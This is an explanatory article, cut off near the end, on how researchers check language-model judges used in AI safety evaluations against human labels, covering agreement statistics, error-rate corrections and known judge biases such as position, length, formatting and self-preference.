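# Checking AI graders against human labels in AI safety research

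## How language models came to grade other models, and how they were first checked

A judge is a language model that grades the outputs of another model, the model under test. Researchers write grading instructions, send the judge each output in turn and combine its verdicts into a result, for example that a chatbot gave harmful answers to one request in ten. This practice is called LLM-as-a-judge, where LLM stands for large language model. Judges make mistakes, so researchers commonly have people grade a sample of the same outputs. A person's verdict on one output is a human label, and the share of outputs on which two raters give the same verdict is their agreement rate. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) treats agreement with people as the most important test of a judge. This norm comes mainly from a study of chatbots, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng,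 Chiang and colleagues (2023). The study found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

### Why safety experiments need a judge

Many safety experiments test jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. The model responds in free text, which may be a refusal, a set of instructions, or a lecture followed by partial instructions. Researchers want to report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack counts as having produced a harmful answer. To do so, they need a person or a program to read every response, and there can be thousands. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) put 631 toxin-design prompts to each of 32 models, which produced 20,192 responses.

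Early jailbreak studies used string matching to judge whether an attack had worked, as Mu (2026) recounts in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. A program checked whether the response began with a stock refusal phrase, and if it did not, the attack counted as a success. This method takes little compute and anyone can reproduce it, but a model can fail to refuse and still give no useful help. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) looked into an earlier claim that merely translating questions into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safety training 43% of the time. When they tried to reproduce it, the outputs were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They then had people rate responses to 17 jailbreak methods and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. String matching overrated the responses by 0.484 on average, about half the scale. Its ranking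 of the methods also correlated negatively, though loosely, with the human ranking (the rank correlation was −0.394, where 1 is the same order and −1 is the exact reverse).

Phrase lists can miss refusals too. Glass and Miron (2026), in *CompOrca*, ran a widely used list over 4.2 million examples of training data and compared the results with a judge's labels. Only 12.6% of the responses it flagged were correct, partly because "I cannot" also appears in many normal answers, and it found only 6.3% of those it should have. The comparison is unfair to the list, which was built to score jailbreaks, whereas Glass and Miron were looking for any response that failed to deliver what the user asked for, including "the passage does not say". Phrase matching can work fairly well when the only question is whether a model refused. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), it agreed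 with human labels on 90.0% of responses to a standard test of over-cautious refusal, compared with 96.3% for a trained classifier. It fails at judging whether a response would help someone do harm, which safety researchers usually care about more.

People can answer that question, but their labelling is slow and expensive. Souly and colleagues spent their $2,500 labelling budget on 1,361 responses, each rated by five people, which comes to about $1.84 a response. At that rate, labelling the 20,192 toxin responses would cost about $37,000. With their judge running on the small model GPT-4o-mini, they could try a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 prompts and score the results in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar.

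Safety researchers had trained a model to grade other models' answers before 2023. For *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception, and graded several models' answers by hand. Because hand grading was expensive, they also trained a version of GPT-3 to predict their verdicts, using about 22,000 answers marked true or false. It matched the human verdict 90–96% of the time on models left out of its training. But it had learned only one task, from one sort of answer. *WebGPT* (2021), which tested a model that could search the web, used human raters on the same benchmark because its model's answers were too unlike those the trained judge had seen. By 2023 general chat models could follow grading instructions written in plain English, so researchers no longer needed to train a new judge for each new grading task.

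### What a judge receives and returns

A judge takes in a prompt and produces text, like any other chat model. The prompt holds the grading instructions, the user's question and the answer or answers to grade. The judge usually writes a short explanation and then a verdict in a fixed format that a script can pick out. Souly and colleagues give their judge the forbidden request, the response and a scoring guide. It returns three scores: whether the model refused (0 or 1), and how specific and how convincing the response was, each from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The final score is

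score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A response that does not refuse, with 3 for specific and 5 for convincing, gets (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Any refusal gets zero.

Zheng and colleagues described three formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge is given one question with two answers and picks the better answer or declares a tie. This suits a contest between chatbots, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs, and 32 models make 496. In single-answer grading, the judge is given one answer and scores it, from 1 to 10 in their prompt. This scales much better and is closer to what a safety researcher wants to know, since "is this response harmful?" is a question about one response. However, single scores may miss small differences between two answers, and they are likely to shift if the judge is replaced with another model.

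Reference-guided grading adds a correct solution to the prompt, because the answers being graded can mislead the judge. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a question about the total price of some books, with two wrong answers, $115 and $295. GPT-4 calculated the three subtotals correctly ($100, $90 and $90), but added them up to $295 and marked that answer correct. When given the same question without the answers, it got $280. On ten maths questions, each judged twice with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. This fell to 6 when it was told to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it wrote a solution separately and was then shown that solution as a reference. More recent work on exam marking also suggests that a reference answer helps. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, removed the marking criteria from the judges' prompts but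 kept the official answer, and found no measurable change. When the official answer was removed as well, a measure of how consistent the marks were fell from 0.888 to 0.628.

Rubric grading, which has since become common, splits the verdict into a list of criteria, and the judge answers yes or no to each. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark built from Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge also cites the passage that justifies each verdict, and the score is the share of criteria met. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) studied the medical summaries that Google's search engine generates. It graded 3,474 summaries on 41,180 criteria, with a separate request to the judge for each criterion. About 29,000 of the criteria described something the summary should contain, and about 12,000 described something it should avoid. In safety work, a criterion is often a kind of violation. For example,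 the judge in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) decides whether a response is an instance of a given undesirable behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that splitting the verdict into parts helps. Mu compared six ways of scoring jailbreaks on the same human-labelled responses, and the two prompted methods that agreed best with people both built their score from parts. But splitting does not always help, since a prompt with three explicit criteria was among the weakest.

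### The 2023 agreement study

Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could replace people in ranking chatbots. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, with ten questions in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Six models answered them: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chatbot. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Each person judged at least 20 questions, could skip up to five, and was paid $20 for judging 20. The study collected around 3,000 votes, and the public version released by LMSYS (2023), the group behind the study, contains 3,300.

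A larger, less controlled sample came from Chatbot Arena, a free website where anyone could ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. Zheng and colleagues drew 3,000 votes from the 30,000 the site gathered in its first month.

The best-known figure comes from the first turns of MT-Bench, where GPT-4, comparing answers in pairs, agreed with a human rater 85% of the time. Two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time, though both figures leave out a good deal.

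| First turns of MT-Bench | Ties and inconsistent verdicts left out | Everything counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human | 85% (859 votes) | 66% (1,343 votes) |
| Two humans | 81% (479 votes) | 63% (721 votes) |
| Chance | 50% | 33% |

Zheng and colleagues counted a verdict as a tie if it flipped when they swapped the order of the two answers, a sign of position bias. Dropping all ties removes 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, those where at least one side could not separate the answers. With ties included, GPT-4 and a human agreed on two-thirds of comparisons. On second turns, humans agreed with each other slightly more often (67%) than with GPT-4 (66%). On the Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time without ties and 64% with them.

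Agreement between two humans is also an easier standard to meet than it looks. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human agreement is one third. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people and scores two thirds, just by siding with the majority. Zheng and colleagues pointed this out and calculated a ceiling, the rate at which individual raters agreed with the majority vote. On first turns, that was 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4's 85% without ties is therefore about halfway between the human agreement rate and the ceiling, while its 66% with ties is much closer to the human agreement rate.

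Agreement also depends on which models are being compared. Even with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time for pairs of models of similar quality, and nearly 100% of the time for pairs where one model was much better, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B. An average over all the pairs therefore depends on how many easy ones the researchers included, and it is least informative about the comparison a developer often needs, between two versions of a model that are close in quality.

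### The raters who changed their minds

When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the voting screen showed GPT-4's written verdict. The rater could call it wrong, call it reasonable but keep their vote, or call it reasonable and change their vote. Raters called the verdict reasonable in 75% of these cases, including 34% in which they were willing to change their vote and 41% in which they kept it. They called it wrong in the other 25%.

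This is a problem for treating human labels as ground truth, because the agreement rate counts every difference between judge and human as an error by the judge. If the humans changed their votes in a third of those cases after a second look, agreement would rise from 85% to roughly 90% with no change in the judge.

One explanation is that the raters had made mistakes and GPT-4 caught them. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project labelling what short texts reveal about their speakers, a model did find examples that human annotators had missed, such as an Italian complaint that a dish did not look vegetarian.

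Another explanation is that people defer to confident suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 people tagged quotes from community discussions by theme. The majority's tags overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when people worked unaided and by 81–87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's measured accuracy against the human labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its tags were the same. Zheng and colleagues' raters voted before they saw anything from GPT-4, so their first votes were independent of it, but any later change of mind was not. The study had no control group in which raters saw an equally fluent argument against a vote on which they and GPT-4 agreed, so we can't tell how many of the 34% would have yielded to any well-written objection.

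The responses of the 41% who conceded the point but kept their vote suggest, by contrast, that both verdicts were defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that this is common and that many outputs have no single correct label. A form that makes raters pick one option hides this, so they suggest letting raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable.

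All three probably contributed, but the 2023 data cannot separate their effects. Raters in other studies also disagreed, so the problem is hard to dismiss as careless voting by students. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five raters labelled each reply in a set of conversations, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the replies. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), physicians judged whether medical answers met simple yes/no criteria, and their agreement with each other was 0.756 on a scale where 1 is full agreement.

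Many researchers now report how well the judge agrees with a human alongside how well two humans agree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how models respond when users disagree with them. One expert labelled 320 responses to check the judge, and another relabelled 100 of those to check the first expert. On one of the labels, agreement corrected for chance was 0.52 between the judge and the human and 0.54 between the two humans. The judge was about as reliable as a second person on that label, but neither was very reliable.

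The six models behind the 2023 figures are long out of date, and a model no longer has to be the best available to match human raters. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with people on 1,994 items and classed many of the judges as human-like, including a freely downloadable model with only 20 billion parameters. Nobody can cleanly repeat the original test on a current model, because the MT-Bench data are public and may have ended up in the training data of newer models, as *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) warns.

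A bigger limitation for safety research is that Zheng and colleagues studied helpfulness, combining accuracy, relevance and creativity into one verdict. They acknowledged that their study "largely neglects safety". They expected similar methods to work for honesty and harmlessness with a modified prompt, but did not test this.

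## How to check a judge against human labels

Zheng and colleagues studied which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Safety researchers more often want a rate, such as the share of responses that are harmful. A judge that agrees with people most of the time can still get that rate badly wrong. To check a judge, researchers fix the grading rubric, draw a sample of outputs from their own experiment, and have several people label it without seeing the judge's verdicts. They then measure how well the labelers agree with each other and with the judge. Finally, they use the judge's measured error rates to correct the result they report.

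### Rubric, sample and labels

The human raters and the judge should work from the same written rubric, because small differences in wording can affect the labels. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the expert who checked the judge used the codebook from the judge's prompt. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) had a judge sort about 2.4 million responses into six categories, including refusal and compliance. They ran three versions of the judge's prompt, and one had a different rule from the human rater's guide for responses that refuse and then comply anyway. If the judge and the human disagree on such a response, the difference in instructions may be the cause.

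If researchers rewrite the rubric after seeing where the judge went wrong, they need fresh outputs for the final check. Otherwise they are testing the judge on the examples they used to improve it.

The calibration set consists of the outputs that both people and the judge grade. These should come from the experiment itself, because a judge's error rates can change with the kind of output, as a later section describes. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, the human rater labelled 105 responses, all from GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The check therefore does not cover the other ten models, which produced more than 99% of the study's responses.

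People should label without seeing the judge's verdict, because suggestions sway raters. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, compared two methods for making a model describe its own hidden behaviour and also hid from raters which method had produced each response. However, hiding too much can deprive raters of context they need. Gupta and Tanwisuth showed their rater only the response, without the user's request, and later found cases where the request would have helped to tell safe help from an ordinary answer.

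At least two people should label some of the same outputs, so that readers can distinguish the judge's errors from one person's quirks. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, a second expert rechecked some of the labels without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's.

### Agreement, kappa and error rates

Suppose people label 200 outputs and find that 10 are harmful. Judge A passes everything. Judge B flags 10 outputs, of which five are harmful. Judge C flags 20, including all 10 harmful ones. Each judge makes ten mistakes, so all three have the same agreement rate, 95%.

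| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Sensitivity | 0 (0 of 10) | 0.50 (5 of 10) | 1 (10 of 10) |
| Specificity | 1 (190 of 190) | 0.97 (185 of 190) | 0.95 (180 of 190) |
| Precision | undefined | 0.50 (5 of 10) | 0.50 (10 of 20) |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. Judge A is useless despite its 95%. Judge C is probably the best choice if missing a harmful output is worse than raising a false alarm.

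Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would give:

kappa = (agreement rate − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each flagged outputs at random but at their usual rate. Judge B and the people each flag 5% of outputs. At random, they would both flag 0.25% and both pass 90.25%, so chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = 0.47. Judge A's chance agreement is 95%, the same as its actual agreement, so its kappa is zero.

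Many published checks still rely on raw agreement. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and warn that exact-match agreement overstates how good judges are because it doesn't correct for chance. A pilot by Reynolds (2026), in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, resembles the Judge A case. Three models answered the same 18 prompts, and a judge labelled the 54 responses in six ways, such as whether the task succeeded and whether the response was risky. The judge agreed with Reynolds's own labels 67% to 98% of the time. But on five of the six kinds of label, always giving the most common answer would have done at least as well as the judge or come within four percentage points of it. On safety risk, it would have done better (80% against the judge's 72%), and the judge missed all 11 responses that Reynolds had labelled risky.

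The pilot is too small to show that the judge is no better than a constant answer. For four of the six kinds of label, the 95% interval for kappa includes zero, but the intervals are wide. Reynolds calculated them by resampling the 18 prompts rather than the 54 responses, because the three responses to each prompt are not independent, and treating them as if they were would generally make the intervals too narrow.

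Kappa can mislead too, because it depends on how varied the labels are, so it is hard to interpret without their distribution. In *GeopoliticalQA* (2026), three analysts scored the same 100 items. All three agreed on 63% of them and at least two agreed on 99%, but their average kappa was only 0.24. Most items got a score of 3, so chance agreement was high, and one analyst was stricter than the others. The reverse happened in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), where a judge matched the experts' combined score exactly on only 67% of items but had a kappa of 0.84. The scores had five levels, the judge was nearly always within one level, and this version of kappa penalises small differences less than large ones.

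A judge may also be unable to recognise one category, and an overall agreement figure won't show this. Gupta and Tanwisuth's judge agreed with their human rater on 72 of 105 responses (69%, kappa 0.56). It matched 35 of the 38 responses that the rater called compliance, but only 5 of the 27 that the rater called safe help. It called 15 of those 27 compliance and six refusal. The paper's main analysis uses only refusals, and the judge matched 18 of the rater's 21. But it also labelled the six safe-help responses as refusals, so its precision on refusals was at most 18 out of 24 (75%). Gupta and Tanwisuth reviewed the disagreements and concluded that both the judge and the rater had sometimes misapplied the rubric. They also compared the three versions of the judge's prompt with each other and got a higher kappa of 0.75, but this shows only that the judge is consistent, since all three versions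 can share the same mistake.

When harmful outputs are rare, researchers often over-sample the ones the judge flagged to avoid labeling hundreds of harmless responses. This leaves precision unchanged but distorts sensitivity. Suppose people check all 10 outputs that Judge B flagged and 10 of the 190 it passed. The five harmful outputs it missed are among those 190, so the sample will probably contain none of them, in which case the judge's sensitivity will appear to be 1 instead of 0.5. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each group by its share of all outputs, but an estimate based on only ten passed outputs will still be rough.

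### When the human raters disagree

Most of these statistics need one correct label for each output, but people often disagree about what it is. Researchers therefore usually compare the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* presents a statistical test for comparing a judge with human labellers. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items. Researchers leave out one person at a time and compare how well that person and the judge each agree with the remaining people. The judge can pass even if it does slightly worse than the person, because it is much cheaper. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some prompt.

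Large labelling projects rarely have every rater label every item. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) designed a version that needs several labels for each item, but they don't have to come from the same raters throughout. For each item, they draw three human labels at random, then make a second panel by replacing one of the three with the judge's label. They compare the level of agreement within each panel, and repeat this on many resamples of the items. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, including it raises disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if the human panel scores 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its disagreement is 0.40, and the mixed panel's score can fall to about 0.56.

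With a standard prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. With the best of five prompts for each combination, they passed in 95. The result depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one task is weak evidence about another. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because a pass is very weak evidence of a judge's quality when the human raters barely agree with each other. They also note that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters.

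A judge can match the average human rating well and still differ from people systematically. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared GPT-4's safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations with those of 112 people who had each rated all of them. GPT-4's ratings tracked the average human rating more closely than those of about four in five individual raters. But it rated as safe 27 conversations that most people called unsafe, and in 17 of these the chatbot had given harmless-looking advice on a matter such as health or law. It rated as unsafe 21 that most people called safe, and in 15 of these the chatbot had made a biased statement or had failed to condemn one by the user. A larger sample would not average these differences out, because they reflect different views about what is unsafe. GPT-4 also did no better than chance at predicting which of two racial groups had rated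 a conversation as less safe.

Sometimes a single rater would accept more than one label, which *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls rating indeterminacy. For example, a response might decline to reproduce a long extract from a book but summarise it. A person who has to choose one label might pick "safe help" while the judge picks "compliance", even if each would have accepted the other's answer. This counts as an error in the agreement rate. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters mark every reasonable label. That seems well worth the extra effort for categories with unclear boundaries, but less so for a question such as whether a response contains a working exploit.

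### Correcting the headline rate

Even a judge that performs as well as one more person makes errors, and these can bias the rate it produces. The judge flags some harmful outputs correctly and some harmless ones by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

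true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.8 flags 30% of outputs as harmful. The corrected rate of harmful outputs is (0.3 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. Of 1,000 outputs, about 143 are harmful. The judge flags 129 of these and 171 of the 857 harmless ones, so more than half of its flags are false alarms.

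The problem is worst when harm is rare. If only 1% of outputs were harmful, this judge would flag about 21%. Its raw flag rate is too high when the true rate of harm is below two-thirds, and too low when it is above that.

The correction is accurate only if the estimates of sensitivity and specificity are. If the specificity of 0.8 came from 50 harmless outputs, of which the judge passed 40, its 95% interval runs from about 0.67 to 0.89. Putting those two values into the formula gives a corrected rate between 0 and about 24%. This range doesn't account for error in the other two numbers in the formula.

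Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine all three sources of error in one confidence interval. They assume that people have already settled their disagreements, so that each output has one true label. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + T² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Here F is the flagged rate, T the corrected rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The judge grades n outputs in the experiment, and the calibration set contains m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful outputs. For a 95% interval, Lee and colleagues take 1.96 standard errors on either side of T, with small adjustments for small samples. In simulations with 200 human labels, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate F almost never contained it, except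 at a few values of the true rate.

In the example, with 1,000 outputs and a calibration set of 50 harmful and 50 harmless ones, Lee and colleagues' method gives an interval from 0 to about 26%. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from the specificity term, so grading more outputs with the judge would hardly help. Raising the number of harmless calibration outputs to 200 would narrow the interval to about 6–22%. They suggest labelling about ten outputs of each kind first, then using the judge's error rates on those to decide how to divide the remaining labels. In this example, their rule gives roughly three harmless outputs for every harmful one.

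Once people have labelled a calibration set, adding a judge may not improve the estimate. A random sample of 100 human labels, with no judge, would estimate a 14% rate to within about 7 percentage points, which is better than the interval of 0 to 26%. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than human labels alone, assuming it can grade an unlimited number of outputs. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85. Even at 0.95, the corrected judge is better only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%, which excludes many experiments on rare harms. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

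### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published it in 2023. The later version, PPI++, estimates the rate as

human rate in the calibration set + λ × (judge's rate on all outputs − judge's rate in the calibration set).

Suppose people label 15% of a random calibration set harmful. The judge flags 32% of that set but only 30% of all outputs, which suggests that the set happens to contain slightly too many harmful-looking responses. The corrected estimate is 15 + λ(30 − 32), or 13% when λ = 1. PPI++ chooses λ to minimize the estimate's variance. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the human rate of 15%.

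In exchange, the calibration set has to resemble the experiment more closely. When Lee and colleagues simulated calibration sets with a different true rate from the experiment, prediction-powered inference gave biased results and the 1978 formula did not. But the formula avoided bias only because the simulated judge had the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets. That assumption often fails when researchers compare two models.

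### Comparing two models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring a judge's error rates on one model's outputs and using them to correct the results for another can reverse the result. Researchers may do this because human labels are expensive. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers, so the true difference in accuracy was known. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points better. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. A J of zero means that the judge does no better than chance.

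The raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with a shared calibration set widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. J is the denominator of the correction formula, so a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. Giving each model its own calibration set removed the false confidence, but widened the interval to run from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, three times the true difference.

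Unequal error rates are a warning sign, but a shared correction can be wrong even when the rates are similar. On maths questions, the two models were almost exactly level and Fiedler found no clear difference in J, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ gave a difference of under one point. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and making a weaker claim when J is low or differs between models. A safety researcher comparing two models, or the same model with and without a jailbreak, therefore needs human labels for both sides of the comparison.

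Kutsyk and Zieliński compared two methods, using results that depended on several judge decisions. They point out that most of these decisions could be right while the combination was wrong, so they validated the final labels behind their headline figures rather than each step. Six raters, four people and two AI models, labelled samples for each method. Kutsyk and Zieliński then corrected each rate by weighting the raters' verdicts on flagged and passed responses by how common each group was. The AI raters may share some of the judge's faults, but on the main label the judge's kappa was 0.53 both against the four people alone and against all six raters.

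The correction changed some findings much more than others. By the judge's labels, the new method cut the rate at which models described a behaviour they did not have from 59% to 29%. After correction the fall was from 59% to 35%, and on the three volunteers' labels alone it was only from 51% to 40%. The judge had also counted 420 of 500 responses in one test as describing a model's behaviour in general terms, and the human labels reduced this to between 110 and 150. Correction changed which method did better in only one of seven tests, though each corrected rate in those tests rests on only about seven responses per verdict.

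## Known biases of judges and how they are measured

Human labels show how often a judge is wrong, but not why. A judge may consistently favour the first answer, the longer one, the neatly formatted one or the one it wrote itself. Researchers usually test for such a bias by changing one feature that should not matter and checking whether the verdict changes. These tests often need no human labels, because the researchers know in advance what an unbiased judge would do.

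### Position

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers, and then had three judges compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Claude-v1 picked whichever answer came first 75% of the time. Much of this was a preference for the name "Assistant A", which the prompt gave to the first answer. When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude-v1 was consistent on 56.2% of pairs and leaned towards the second answer.

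The usual remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and count the pair as a tie if its preferred answer changes. This doubles the number of judge calls. Randomising the order needs only one call per pair and cancels the bias on average over many comparisons, but any single verdict may still be wrong.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five later judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. In each pair of answers, neither was better, so the correct verdict was a tie. The bias score is

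share of pairs where the judge picks the answer with the suspect feature − share where it picks the other one.

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no lean either way. A judge that picks the first answer in 60% of pairs, the second in 20%, and calls the rest ties would score 0.4. All five judges scored 0.04 or less for position bias.

Soumik's position test does not show that position bias has gone away, because it used two identical answers. The 2023 judges also called identical answers a tie every time, but they failed when the answers differed slightly. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used different answers to the same question and found that swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Its judges were open-weight models from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

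Gemma 2 reversed its verdict on 78.8% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, which is too often for random error alone to explain. If a judge favors one answer and independently picks it with probability p in each order, its two verdicts will conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. A reversal rate of 78.8% is about what we would expect from a judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time regardless of content.

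Counting reversals as ties can also make a judge less accurate. Soumik tried it on LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer in each pair is clearly better and the other is only superficially appealing. A tie is therefore always wrong, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. But on ordinary chatbot comparisons, the same method raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 percentage points. Safety researchers who grade one response at a time avoid the problem because there is no second answer to swap.

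### Length and formatting

Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to favour longer answers even when they are no better. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, and put the rephrased items before the originals, so that a five-item list became a ten-item list with every point repeated. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version better in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

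The later judges differ even in the direction of their length bias. When Soumik paired answers with padded versions almost three times as long, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, where positive scores favor the longer answer. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answer (−0.12). In separate pairs, where Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, all five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. The judges that favored unpadded answers therefore did not simply prefer shorter ones.

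Length and quality are harder to separate in ordinary answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models ranked one another's answers to doctors' questions. Answers twice as long tended to rank about 1.3 places higher out of eight. Some of that advantage may be deserved, because a longer medical answer can cover more of what a doctor needs.

Formatting had a much larger effect in Soumik's tests. The judges compared the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup chatbots use for headings, bold text and bullet points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76 in favour of markdown, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3 70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10. People might prefer markdown too, so Soumik asked two annotators to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose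 it 73–97% of the time. Two annotators are very few, but the gap is large for most of the judges.

Researchers can strip formatting before judging, or tell the judge to ignore it. Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving a verdict also helped somewhat, lowering the style score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. None of the remedies reduced length bias in every judge. Since judges can favor either longer or shorter answers, a correction tuned on one judge could increase the bias in another. Tone can also sway verdicts about safety, as the next section describes.

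### Self-preference

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality warrants. It is hard to measure because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one about 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They had too little data to determine whether the bias exists.

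*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. The study had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model its own summary alongside one by another model or a person. Separate prompts asked which summary was better and which one the model had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. After further training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them.

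A second experiment changed only the labels. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured whichever summary was labelled as their own, even when the label was false. The other set showed no clear effect, and neither did Llama 2. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not prove that recognition causes self-preference. The training might also have taught the models a habit of choosing their own text, which carried over to their quality judgements.

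#### The missing control

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue that many earlier tests mistake uncertainty for favouritism. These tests count how often a judge votes for its own answer when another model's answer was better, which rules out deserved preference. But because the judge got these questions wrong, it may not know which answer is right, and would then vote for its own about half the time by guessing.

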